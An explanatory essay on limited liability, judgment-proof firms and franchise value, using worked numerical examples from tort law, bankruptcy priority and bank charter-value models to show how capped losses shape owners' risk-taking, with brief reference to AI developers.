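# Limited liability, franchise value and risk-taking by firms that develop dangerous technologies

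## Who pays when a firm causes more harm than it can pay for

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts. Suppose a company has property worth $20 million and no debts, and an explosion at its plant does $100 million of damage to the town next door. A court can order the company to pay the full $100 million, but the victims will collect only $20 million. The shareholders will lose the $20 million they had in the company, and the victims or their insurers will bear the remaining $80 million.

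The shortfall also affects how likely the explosion is. Owners who can lose at most 20 have less reason to prevent it than owners who would have to pay 100. But if the company has many profitable years ahead of it, its owners could lose those future profits as well as the property, which gives them a reason to be careful. Lawyers and economists have studied both effects in chemical works, oil shipping, nuclear power and banking, and more recently among developers of advanced AI.

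### The company and its shareholders

A company (in American usage, a corporation) is a legal person. It can own property, borrow and sign contracts in its own name, and its creditors sue it rather than the people behind it. In Delaware, where many of the largest American companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets any person or firm create one by filing a certificate. The company then exists in perpetuity unless the certificate sets an end date. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, the classic economic defence of limited liability, warn against taking this legal person too literally. They describe a corporation as only a name for a set of contracts among managers, workers and the people who supply capital. On this view, a company's losses always fall on some group of people, and the law decides which group.

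Under the Delaware Code, shareholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless the company's certificate of incorporation imposes some liability on them or they are liable for their own conduct, such as personally dumping waste. The statute mentions "debts" but not torts, the civil wrongs (such as a careless injury or a poisoned well) for which victims can claim damages. Courts have nonetheless applied limited liability to torts for more than a century. They do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay, which Easterbrook and Fischel liken to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". This happens almost entirely to owners of companies with a handful of shareholders and to parent companies that own a subsidiary outright.

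A person who buys a company's share for $100 risks only $100, and so does a person who buys its bond for $100 or sells it $100 of goods on credit. A bank that lends to a business that buries toxic waste can lose the loan, but it won't have to pay for the clean-up. Shareholders differ from these creditors because they elect the directors and keep whatever profit remains after everyone else has been paid.

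### The order of payment in bankruptcy

When a company cannot pay its debts, a trustee may sell its property and divide the proceeds. Lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral. A bank with a mortgage on the factory, for example, takes the factory or the proceeds of its sale, up to the amount of the loan. GovInfo's *Distribution of property of the estate*, the official text of section 726 of the US Bankruptcy Code, sets the order in which the remaining money is paid out. Priority claims are paid first, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain wages and taxes. General unsecured creditors follow, then creditors who filed late without a good excuse, then fines and punitive damages, then interest. Anything left goes back to the debtor, which for a company means its shareholders. If the money runs out partway through a class, everyone in that class receives the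 same fraction of their claim.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that ordinary accident victims rank behind secured lenders in bankruptcy and share equally with general creditors. A man with burned lungs therefore recovers the same fraction of what he is owed as an unpaid office-furniture supplier. Any punitive damages he won rank lower still.

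The size of the gap therefore depends on how the owners financed the company. Suppose a firm has property worth $50 million and a $30 million bank loan secured by its plant. After an accident, the bank takes its $30 million, which leaves $20 million. If the firm owes $100 million to the victims and $25 million to suppliers without security, each of these creditors gets 16 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $16 million, the suppliers $4 million and the shareholders nothing. If the owners had financed the same $50 million entirely with shares and the firm had no other debts, the victims would have received $50 million. Borrowing against the plant thus reduces what an accident can cost the owners, and they can do it long before any accident happens.

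Shareholders can also avoid paying by dissolving the company before the harm is discovered. State laws commonly let creditors pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, and only for what those shareholders received in the dissolution. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that many hazards stay hidden for much longer than that. The company may no longer exist when people harmed by a slow-acting chemical become ill.

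In a liquidation under American law, only individuals can receive a discharge, the order that cancels a debtor's remaining debts. The company therefore still owes its victims the unpaid $80 million, but it has nothing left to pay them with.

A firm's limited assets can also reduce what victims recover in cases that never reach bankruptcy. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a firm that causes $150 million of harm but has only $10 million that creditors could seize and $50 million of liability insurance. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning at trial but could collect at most $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million on average and the victim gains by accepting a $45 million settlement. If the shareholders were liable and rich enough to pay, the same trial would be worth $100 million and the victim would refuse anything less. After a $45 million settlement, the public record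 would show a solvent firm that settled a claim within its insurance cover, with no sign of a shortfall.

### Limited liability and empty pockets

Two separate limits, often confused, can keep victims from being fully compensated. The first is limited liability, a legal rule that protects shareholders from the firm's debts. The second is a lack of wealth. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses "judgment-proof" for anyone who cannot pay in full the amount for which a court has found them liable. In his simplest example, which involves no company, a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will treat the harm as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can be made to pay.

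The company in the opening example shows how the two limits interact. If its only shareholder has a private fortune of $500 million, the victims are left $80 million short entirely because of limited liability, and without that rule they would collect everything. If she has only $15 million of her own, abolishing the rule would raise the victims' total to $35 million and still leave $65 million unpaid. If she had never formed a company and ran the plant as a sole trader with $20 million in total, the victims would again be $80 million short, but limited liability would play no part.

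Writers on both sides of the debate agree that making shareholders pay would not fully remove the temptation to take too much risk. Hansmann and Kraakman, who would make them pay, accept that full liability only pushes the limit back to the point of personal bankruptcy. Easterbrook and Fischel, who would not, say that any person or firm with too little to cover its expected liabilities is tempted to take too much risk, and that limited liability may make this worse. How much a change in the rule could achieve therefore depends on how rich the owners are compared with the harm. It would achieve rather little if an accident did several times more harm than all of them together could pay for.

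### Who can charge for the risk

Most of a company's creditors are voluntary creditors, meaning that they chose to deal with it. A lender who sees a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the whole loan will ask for roughly two percentage points more interest. Lenders also write conditions into the loan that forbid the riskiest uses of the money, and they often demand a personal guarantee from the owner of a small firm. Suppliers can insist on cash, workers can hold out for higher wages, and customers can shop elsewhere. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability does not make voluntary creditors worse off, because they receive compensation in advance for the risk that the firm will fail. The owners pay for their protection through higher interest rates, and a firm that can credibly promise to be careful borrows more cheaply.

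The family living beside the plant had no contract with the firm, had negotiated no price for the risk, and may not have known what the plant made. They are involuntary creditors. The harm to them is called third-party harm because they are not the firm's customers, investors or lenders, and so could not bargain over the risk. The owners alone decide how much property to leave available to pay their claims.

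Hansmann and Kraakman class a victim as a voluntary or involuntary creditor by asking whether he could, before the injury, have assessed the risk and declined to deal with the firm. By this test, a bank that lent to a chemical company is a voluntary creditor, but a worker whom the company exposed to a carcinogen without telling him is an involuntary one, even though he had an employment contract. Customers can be either, depending on what they could find out. Even an imperfectly informed customer, though, disciplines a firm in a way that a bystander cannot. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, studies AI developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and finds that market pressure adds to the effect of legal liability where a firm's product hurts its buyers, and adds least where a catastrophe harms outsiders.

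Easterbrook and Fischel concede that involuntary creditors bear an uncompensated risk, but think critics exaggerate its size because companies often buy more insurance than their assets are worth. Managers can't diversify their careers as shareholders diversify their investments, so they will want insurance against accidents that would end their careers. The insurer then becomes a voluntary creditor and charges the company for the risk it imposes on others. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, such as those involving delivery vans. It is much weaker for disasters, as Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge, because insurers may refuse risks that would strike many policyholders at once, and their policies exclude very large losses.

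### What limited liability is for

The usual argument for limited liability is that it lets investors spread their savings across many companies. If an investor divides her savings equally among a hundred firms and one collapses, she loses 1 per cent. If she were liable for all the firms' debts, the creditors of any one of them could take her house, and each new investment would add to her risk instead of spreading it. She would therefore invest in only a few firms and watch them closely. Companies would pay more for capital, and managers would turn down worthwhile but risky projects, such as a new drug, because their shareholders could no longer bear the loss if a project failed.

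The second benefit of limited liability is a working stock market. Without limited liability, creditors would pursue the rich shareholders, so the same share would be worth less to a millionaire than to a student, and no single market price could emerge. Shareholders would also have to monitor one another's wealth, because each sale to a poorer buyer would leave more of the potential debt with the remaining shareholders. With limited liability, it doesn't matter who the other shareholders are. An outsider can buy a badly run company at the market price and replace its managers, and Easterbrook and Fischel consider this threat one of the main reasons managers work hard.

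These benefits are large, but mainly for companies with many passive shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel say that most of these benefits vanish where a few owners run the business, because those owners watch it anyway and rarely sell their shares. The argument also applies more to lenders than to bystanders. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract debts but deny that the usual arguments justify it for torts. The dispute continues, and LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would put the liability on whoever controls the company.

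### Terms and symbols

The liability rule determines whether the victims have a claim. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it must pay only if it took less care than the law requires. A firm that met the negligence standard therefore owes nothing, and its victims bear the whole 100 even if the firm could easily have paid.

Care is spending or effort that makes accidents less likely or less severe. The activity level is how much of the dangerous activity the firm carries on. For a driver, care is caution on each mile, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. In Shavell's example of a power company, the decision to build a nuclear plant concerns the activity level, and the safety budget of the finished plant concerns care. Negligence liability mainly affects care, because a firm that runs ten plants properly instead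 of one pays nothing for the extra accidents.

A tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss. A near-miss is an accident that shows a catastrophe was possible but does little enough harm that the firm can pay for it. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. In risk-shifting, the owners go further and choose a riskier course because they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses.

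Five quantities describe the owners' choice. The example values continue the case of the exploding plant, whose owners are now considering skipping a round of safety tests so they can start selling sooner.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Assets: what the firm owns now, net of other debts, that could go towards damages | $20 million |
| F | Franchise value: the present value of the future profits that owners expect if the firm stays in business | $60 million |
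| H | Harm: the loss that an accident causes to people outside the firm, in money | $100 million |
| g | The owners' gain from the risky choice | $1 million |
| d | The rise in accident probability that the choice brings | 0.02 (from 1 per cent to 3 per cent) |

Franchise value (F), which banking research also calls charter value, is the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn beyond a normal return on its property. A firm that expects to earn $6 million a year of such profits indefinitely has an F of $60 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The firm has not yet earned that money, so a trustee cannot simply hand it to the victims of a disaster. If customers leave after the disaster or the government withdraws the firm's licence, F is lost to everyone. If the business is still worth running, the creditors can take it over or sell it as a going concern, and part of F then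 pays for the harm. In both cases, the old shareholders lose F if the claims exceed what the business is worth.

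## How limited liability rewards risk

When an accident does harm H, the owners of a firm with assets A lose the smaller of the two amounts, min(H, A). Assume for now that the owners who were considering skipping a round of safety tests at their plant have only its $20 million of property to lose, and no valuable future profits. Skipping the tests would gain them g = $1 million and raise the probability of a $100 million explosion by d = 0.02. The extra risk costs society an average of 0.02 × 100 = $2 million, twice the gain, but it costs the owners only 0.02 × 20 = $0.4 million. They therefore skip the tests and expect to gain $0.6 million overall.

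Owners in this position will take any risk for which g exceeds d × min(H, A), but the risk is worthwhile for society only if g exceeds d × H. The two thresholds are equal for a firm that can pay for all the harm. At the plant, any shortcut that gains the owners between $0.4 million and $2 million benefits them but leaves society as a whole worse off. That range widens as the firm gets poorer or the possible harm gets larger.

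### Shares as options

Financial economists came to a similar result by asking what shares in an indebted company are worth. Shareholders in such a company hold something very like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price on a later date. When the debt falls due, they can pay it and keep the company, or refuse and let the lenders have it. Merton used this similarity to model corporate borrowing in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). In CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), he called the two structures "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same form.

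Options gain value from uncertainty, because the holder keeps the good outcomes and can walk away from the bad ones. Suppose a company owes $80 million at the end of the year. A safe project would leave it worth $100 million. A risky project would leave it worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability, which also averages $100 million. Under the safe project, shareholders get $20 million and lenders get $80 million. Under the risky one, shareholders get either $70 million or nothing, an average of $35 million, and the lenders' average falls to $65 million. On average, the switch moves $15 million from lenders to shareholders and creates no new value. Shareholders would even prefer a project that left the company worth $140 million or $40 million to the safe one. It would destroy $10 million on average, but their average would still be $30 million.

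Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, describe an owner who promises lenders a low-variance project, sells them bonds priced for that project, and then switches to a high-variance one. They rely on Merton's proof that the shares of an indebted firm rise in value with the variance of the outcome, and they cite Galai and Masulis, who applied option pricing to mergers and investment decisions. The owner gains only at the expense of lenders who don't expect the switch, because those who do will pay only what the bonds will be worth after it. Jensen and Meckling say this is also why nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000.

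The neighbours of a dangerous plant are in the same position as lenders, except that they can't set a price for the risk. O'Reilly's *Static Structural Models*, a textbook account, treats a risky bond as a safe bond combined with a put option on the company's assets. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which here means that shareholders can hand over the assets instead of paying the debt. The plant's owners have the same right against the town, because they can hand over $20 million of property instead of the $100 million they owe.

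Limited liability protects owners most against tail risks, because it works like an option, and an option is worth more when outcomes are more spread out. A firm with assets of $20 million might face a 10 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $1,000 million. Expected harm is $1 million in each case. The smaller accident costs the owners $1 million on average, the same as it costs society, because the firm can pay for it. The catastrophe costs them only $20,000 on average (0.001 × $20 million), because they can lose no more than the firm's assets. They would therefore spend up to $1 million to remove the first hazard but no more than $20,000 to remove the second.

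Worse, the owners would pay up to $980,000 for a redesign that replaced the small hazard with the large one, although expected harm would stay the same. The firm would then probably go decades without an accident, and anyone judging it by its record would think it had become safer.

### How much care owners take

Shavell modelled how the cap on owners' losses affects the care they take. An injurer spends x on care, which lowers the accident probability to p(x), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where H is the harm an accident causes. Under strict liability, owners who consider only average outcomes instead minimise x + p(x)min(H, A), because they pay at most A for an accident.

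Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, compare the level of care that is best for society with the level chosen by owners who cannot pay for all the harm. In their model, p′(x) is the change in accident probability from one more dollar of care, a negative number. Care is best for society when 1 + p′(x)H = 0, where H is the harm from an accident. The last dollar of care then saves exactly a dollar of expected harm. The owners stop when 1 + p′(x)A = 0, where A is the firm's assets. Each dollar of care saves them less than it saves society, so they stop sooner. Their care rises with their assets until the firm can pay in full. Shavell adds that if the assets are low enough, owners take no care at all.

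The following example has three levels of care and a possible harm of 100, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The last three columns show the owners' expected cost under strict liability, which is the cost of care plus the assets they can expect to lose.

| Care | Cost of care | Accident probability | Cost to society | Cost to owners if A = 20 | Cost to owners if A = 50 | Cost to owners if A = 80 |
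|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 5% | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| High | 3 | 3% | 6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

High care has the lowest total cost to society, at 6. Owners do best with no care if their firm has assets of 20, moderate care if it has 50, and high care if it has 80. Moderate care costs 1.5 and cuts the accident probability by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile for owners once assets reach 30 (0.05 × 30 = 1.5). High care costs another 1.5 but cuts the probability by only two more points, so the extra spending is worthwhile for them only once assets reach 75 (0.02 × 75 = 1.5).

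A firm with assets between 30 and 75 therefore buys the cheap, effective precautions but leaves out the expensive last ones, which only the size of the harm could justify. An inspector would still find a safety programme that halves the accident rate.

### Strict liability against negligence

Under a negligence rule where courts require high care, a firm that takes high care spends 3 and owes nothing if an accident happens. If the firm has assets of 50, moderate care has an expected cost of 4 and no care has an expected cost of 5, so the owners choose high care. The break-even point is assets of 30, where no care costs 0.1 × 30 = 3 and moderate care costs 1.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 3. The negligence rule therefore induces the best level of care once assets reach 30, whereas strict liability requires assets of 75.

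The difference arises because moving from moderate to high care reduces the owners' risk more under negligence. It lowers their chance of losing everything from 5 per cent to 3 per cent under strict liability, but from 5 per cent to zero under negligence. For a firm with assets of 50, that reduction is worth 1 under strict liability and 2.5 under negligence. The extra care costs 1.5, so it is worthwhile only under negligence. Shavell shows that negligence has this advantage generally in his model, because injurers start to take efficient care at a level of assets below the harm they might cause.

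A negligence rule does not give the poorest firms a reason to take high care. If a firm has assets of 20, ignoring the standard costs its owners 2 on average, while meeting it costs them 3. The rule also requires a court that can tell what high care would have been and whether the firm took it.

Causation is a further difficulty, because a court may excuse a careless firm if the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, three of the ten accidents expected in every hundred plant-years without care would also happen under high care. If the courts excuse the firm from those, it has only a 2 per cent chance of having to pay when it takes moderate care. Moving to high care is then worthwhile for the firm only once its assets reach 75, as under strict liability, so negligence loses its whole advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan likewise find that negligence with a causation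 test can leave society worse off than strict liability. In their model, the result depends on whether the injurer is insolvent or simply escapes being sued.

### Too much of the dangerous activity

Owners who do not expect to pay for all the harm will also build plants that leave society worse off. In the example, a plant is worth building only if it earns more than 6 before the costs of care and accidents, because those costs total at least 6. Under strict liability, owners with assets of 20 expect to lose only 2, so they build any plant that earns more than 2. They would build a plant that earns 4 and run it without care, causing expected harm of 10 and leaving society worse off by 6.

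Under negligence, a firm with assets of 50 would run the same plant with high care. It would spend 3, keep a profit of 1 and leave the victims with expected harm of 3, so society would still lose 2. More wealth would not change this, because a careful firm owes nothing. Strict liability would stop a firm with assets of 100 from building the plant, because its owners would face the full cost of 6. A legislature choosing between the rules for poor firms must therefore decide whether it is more worried about careless plants or too many plants.

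### Measures that limit the damage

The example assumes that care, like a ship's navigation instruments, makes accidents less likely but does not change their size. Much safety equipment, such as lifeboats, instead reduces the harm once an accident has happened. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) finds that owners whose firm would be insolvent after an accident have no reason to buy such equipment. They would lose everything the firm has whether the harm was large or enormous.

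Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) give a numerical example in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* An injurer has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If it spends less on limiting the damage and the harm rises from 120 to 240, expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10 because it cannot pay more than its assets. If it instead spends less on prevention and the probability of the original accident rises to 20 per cent, expected harm also doubles, but the expected payment doubles too, from 10 to 20. Liability therefore gives a firm that cannot pay for the full harm some reason to prevent accidents but no reason to limit the damage they cause.

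In the 2003 model, owners buy containment only if their assets are at least as large as the contained harm plus the cost of the measure divided by the accident probability. This threshold is very high for rare accidents. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and would do $1,000 million of harm, and a containment system costing $0.5 million would limit the harm to $100 million. The system reduces expected harm by $0.9 million, which is well above its cost, but the owners will buy it only if they have at least 100 + 0.5/0.001 = $600 million in assets. A firm with $300 million would stay solvent after a contained accident, but its owners would still refuse to buy the system because their expected loss is $0.3 million without it, compared with 0.5 + 0.1 = $0.6 million with it, including the purchase cost.

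### Care paid for with the victims' money

Shavell assumed, mainly for convenience, that taking care does not use up the money available for damages. This assumption fits a driver who pays attention to the road better than a railway that installs crossing gates, because money spent on the gates is no longer available if a train hits someone. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when care costs money, an injurer who may go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, so the usual conclusion that it takes too little does not always hold.

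The reason is a hidden subsidy. A dollar spent on care leaves the owners a dollar poorer if there is no accident, but in a ruinous accident they would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway. The dollar therefore costs them only 1 − p on average, and the victims bear the rest through lower compensation. Miceli and Segerson point out that the subsidy equals the accident probability. If it is large enough, it outweighs the owners' reluctance to spend on preventing harm they won't pay for.

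When accidents are rare, the fact that money for care comes out of the firm's exposed assets seldom leads owners to overspend on care. It follows from Miceli and Segerson's equations that, if the probability of an accident is p, owners exceed the socially best level of care only if the assets left after paying for that care would cover more than a fraction 1 − p of the harm. At a probability of 50 per cent, a firm that could pay 60 per cent of the harm would overspend. At 3 per cent, the firm must be able to pay more than 97 per cent of the harm, and at 0.1 per cent, more than 99.9 per cent. A firm that could pay only a fiftieth of the harm from a rare catastrophe is therefore far from overspending. In the example with three levels of care, taking the money for care out of the firm's assets lowers the threshold for moderate care only from 30 to 28.5, and the threshold for high care from 75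 to 74.25.

van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object to Beard's result on other grounds. They ask why the owners would leave spare cash inside a firm that might lose it to accident victims. Sensible owners would pay it to themselves as dividends straight away. Every dollar spent on safety then means a dollar less in dividends, the subsidy disappears, and owners take too little care, as Shavell said. Their argument covers firms financed entirely by shareholders. They allow that the subsidy could survive if a firm bought its safety equipment on credit, on terms that did not depend on how much care it took.

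Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found another reason owners may take too much precaution, and paying dividends does not remove it. Owners may skip lifeboats, which limit the harm from a wreck, and accept that any wreck will ruin the company. They then spend more than the ideal amount on radar to make a wreck less likely. This can happen even if spending on care does not reduce the assets available for damages, and the two conclude that a low accident probability does not rule it out. But by their own proof, when care and damages come from separate budgets, owners overspend on radar only if the firm's assets exceed the harm a wreck would cause with proper lifeboats. A firm that could not cover even that harm buys no lifeboats and too little radar.

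### Owners who choose to be poor

Owners have considerable control over the firm's assets, which the analysis so far has taken as fixed. Suppose a company has assets of 90, made up of a dangerous plant worth 20 and unrelated property worth 70. The plant faces the same three levels of care as before. As a single company under strict liability, it takes high care, at an expected cost to its owners of 3 + 0.03 × 90 = 5.7. The owners then move the plant into a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares the parent holds. If the courts respect the separation, an accident can now cost the owners only 20. They drop all care, which cuts their expected cost by 3.7, to 2, and raises the victims' expected uncompensated loss by 7.7, from 0.3 to 8.

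Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that some tanker owners prepared to split their fleets into companies owning one ship each around the time of the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Such companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. The first figure dates from ten years before the Act, so the rise cannot all be a response to it. In July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Texas trader was offering to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so carry the liability for it, for at least 10 cents a barrel. If the trader had little money, refiners who accepted would be paying him to take on a liability he could not cover.

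Dividends have the same effect without any change in the company's structure, especially if the company borrows against its plant to pay them, because the secured lender is repaid before any accident victim. Lenders may resist if an accident would also destroy their collateral, or may insist on safety measures before they lend. They have less reason to do either if the collateral would survive the accident, as when a tanker spills oil but stays afloat.

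A firm can even become too poor to be worth suing. Miceli and Segerson add legal costs to the model and assume that the injurer pays its own lawyers before the victim collects anything. If a trial costs each side $1 million, a victim who wins against a company with $2 million or less gains nothing after legal costs, so nobody sues and the company's owners take no care. Somewhat richer firms may deliberately spend their assets down to that point. In the model they do so by buying safety equipment, which does some good, but paying a dividend would serve the owners just as well.

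Thinly capitalised firms also have a cost advantage because their prices need not cover harm they will never pay for. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that if large firms have no advantage over small ones in production or accident prevention, imposing liability on an industry leaves only the smallest, undercapitalised firms in business. Even slight economies of scale can change this result, so it is better treated as one pressure on an industry than as a forecast.

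In all these cases the owners still hope that the business will do well. George Akerlof and Paul Romer, writing in 1993 with the American savings and loan failures in mind, used the word "looting" for cases where owners instead pay themselves more than the firm is worth and leave the loss to its creditors, or to a government that has guaranteed its debts. Owners gain from looting when they can take out more today than the business would be worth to them if they kept it going. Suppose the owners of a firm worth $20 million can extract $30 million this year by borrowing from lenders who rely on such a guarantee. Once they have decided to do so, they no longer care how the firm does afterwards. They would accept a deal that added $1 million to this year's payout and cost the firm $5 million next year, because by then the firm will belong to its creditors.

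## When the value of staying in business makes owners prudent

The plant owners who skipped a round of safety tests had only $20 million of property to lose. Suppose they also expect future profits with a present value of $60 million, and an explosion would end the business. An explosion would then cost them $80 million. Skipping the tests makes an explosion two percentage points more likely, so the expected cost of skipping them rises from $0.4 million to $1.6 million (0.02 × $80 million). The owners would gain only $1 million by skipping the tests, so they run them.

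### The condition for a single risky choice

Let p be the probability of an accident if the owners are prudent, and suppose that an accident leaves them with nothing. Prudent owners still have a firm worth A + F with probability 1 − p, so their position is worth (1 − p)(A + F) on average. If they take the risk, they collect g and keep the firm with probability 1 − p − d, which is worth g + (1 − p − d)(A + F) on average. The second amount exceeds the first by g − d(A + F). Owners therefore prefer prudence when

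g < d(A + F).

The starting probability p cancels out, so only the added risk affects the decision. The owners of a very safe plant and the owners of a rather dangerous one would make the same decision about the same shortcut.

Society prefers prudence when g is less than about dH. This threshold is approximate for two reasons. First, if F disappears, society loses something beyond H, but if a rival takes over the customers and earns the profits, society may lose very little beyond H. Second, part of g may be money the firm takes from its competitors, which is not a gain to society. The assets that victims collect are not a further loss, because they only move from the owners to the victims.

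Owners' refusal point is thus roughly (A + F)/H of society's, which is 80 per cent at the plant. The owners are still tempted by harmful shortcuts worth between $1.6 million and $2 million, but without future profits that range began at $0.4 million.

The derivation assumes that the owners keep g whether or not the accident happens, perhaps because they have already paid it out as a dividend. If they would lose g along with the firm, they refuse gains below d(A + F)/(1 − p − d). At the plant, this raises the refusal point only from $1.6 million to $1.65 million. The increase is small when accidents are rare, but the refusal point would double if the risky choice raised the probability of an accident to one half.

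The condition also assumes that the owners decide by expected value, control the decision and know d. If they believe that skipping the tests adds one percentage point of risk when it really adds two, they put the expected cost at $0.8 million and skip them. The prospect of future profits does not lead owners to guard against a danger they have not noticed. Finally, the condition assumes that F is the same whether or not the firm runs the tests, which is false when a rival will take the market from a firm that waits.

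### How much of the future an accident takes away

Suppose a far larger firm has assets of $100 billion and future profits worth $900 billion. It is developing a technology that could do $5 trillion of harm, and a shortcut would raise the probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. If the owners would lose both the assets and the future profits in an accident, they will take the shortcut only if it gains them at least 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion. For society, the shortcut is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 0.001 × $5,000 billion = $5 billion.

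If the owners stood to lose only the firm's assets, they would refuse just those shortcuts worth less than $0.1 billion. Because they would also lose future profits, their threshold is ten times higher, at $1 billion, but society's is $5 billion. A shortcut worth $3 billion would therefore leave the owners $2 billion better off on average and society $2 billion worse off.

This calculation assumes that the accident takes everything from the owners, but it may not. Suppose a court finds that the firm met the legal standard of care and so owes the victims nothing. Some customers leave, and the firm's future profits fall by 20 per cent. The owners then lose $180 billion, so before the accident they would have taken the risk for any gain above 0.001 × 180 = $0.18 billion. This threshold is lower than in the earlier calculation, even though the firm is worth the same, because the accident threatens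 only a fifth of its value.

| What follows the accident | Owners lose ($ billion) | Owners refuse gains below ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm owes nothing, and 20% of F disappears | 180 | 0.18 |
| The firm owes $300 billion, and 20% of F disappears | 480 | 0.48 |
| The firm owes $5 trillion, and 20% of F disappears | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| The firm owes nothing, but the government withdraws its licence and all of F disappears | 900 | 0.90 |

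F restrains owners only to the extent that they would lose it in an accident, and liability is one way they can lose it. In the third case, the firm's assets and the remaining 80 per cent of its future profits are still worth $820 billion after the accident. The victims' claims far exceed that, so the creditors take the business and the shareholders get nothing.

In the example, liability raises the owners' loss from an accident by $820 billion, from $180 billion to $1,000 billion. Someone who looked only at the firm's property might conclude that liability puts just $100 billion at stake. A legal shield against liability therefore weakens prudence most in a valuable firm whose customers would mostly stay after an accident.

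Withdrawing a licence works without a lawsuit, and it is the usual method in banking. A bank needs a charter, an official permission to operate. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, explains that when supervisors take over a failed bank, they either cancel its charter or transfer it to a new owner, so the old owners lose it either way. The old owners also typically lose the right to run another bank.

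### Why future profits cannot pay for a catastrophe

The owners' incentives are the same whether F disappears or passes to the victims, but the victims can recover far more if it passes to them. In the third case above, they could collect at most $820 billion of the $5 trillion they are owed, or about 16 cents on the dollar. If the accident destroyed all of the firm's future profits, they would collect 2 cents on the dollar.

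Even if the accident left the firm's future profits untouched, the victims would collect no more than 20 cents on the dollar.

Future profits can pay for smaller accidents. A firm that owes $300 billion, has $100 billion of assets and expects future profits still worth $720 billion can borrow the missing $200 billion or raise it by selling new shares. Its owners have good reason to do so, because otherwise they would lose a business worth more than the debt. Suarez extends his model to a similar case, in which the shareholders of a failed bank may put in new money to keep it open.

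For larger claims, the amount victims recover depends on what a buyer would pay for the business after the disaster. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, list the sources of a bank's franchise value as efficiency, access to markets protected from competition, and valuable lending relationships. A trustee can't lock and sell these like a building, because skilled staff can resign, borrowers can go elsewhere and the government can open the market to others. Victims who took over such a business would also have to keep it running to collect, possibly including the activity that hurt them.

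F is a forecast, so it can change even if no accident happens. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (1999), in *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization*, point out that a government can reduce banks' franchise value today just by announcing that it will allow more competition later.

Interest rates also affect franchise value, but economists disagree about how. After several American banks failed in 2023, partly because of their exposure to rising interest rates, the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* suggested that franchise value, which does not appear in banks' accounts, could offset some of their losses. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, estimate that franchise value falls when rates rise, which makes the losses worse. If they are right, a bank's future profits shrink when its other assets do, so those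 profits are a poor reserve for paying anyone.

### Banks that can gamble every year

The plant's owners made a single decision about one round of tests, but a bank's owners can gamble every year as long as their gambles succeed. Banking economists have therefore worked out when owners would rather be prudent year after year.

American banks paid a deposit insurance premium that did not depend on how risky they were, and insured depositors had little reason to care about the risk. By the standard option argument, a bank's owners could therefore make their shares more valuable by taking more risk, since the insurer would bear the worst losses. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, objected that this argument ignores the value of the bank's charter. Owners who would lose a valuable charter if their bank failed may prefer to take very little risk, though they become more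 likely to gamble as the charter loses value. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same idea to explain why American banks ran into trouble in the 1980s after decades of apparent stability.

According to Suarez, both Marcus and Keeley used one-period models and took the charter's value as given. But that value depends on what the bank will do later. A bank that gambles every year is likely to fail sooner than a prudent one, so its charter is worth less for each dollar of yearly profit. Suarez solved for the value and the behaviour together. In his model, the value of an open bank is its expected profit this year plus the probability that it survives to next year times its discounted value then.

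Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, built a model of this kind in which a bank chooses between two investments. The prudent one has the higher average return. The gamble pays more if it succeeds, but if it fails the bank cannot repay its depositors. A regulator inspects the books at the end of each period and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full. The model assumes that the regulator cannot fully observe the investments beforehand, since it could otherwise forbid the gamble.

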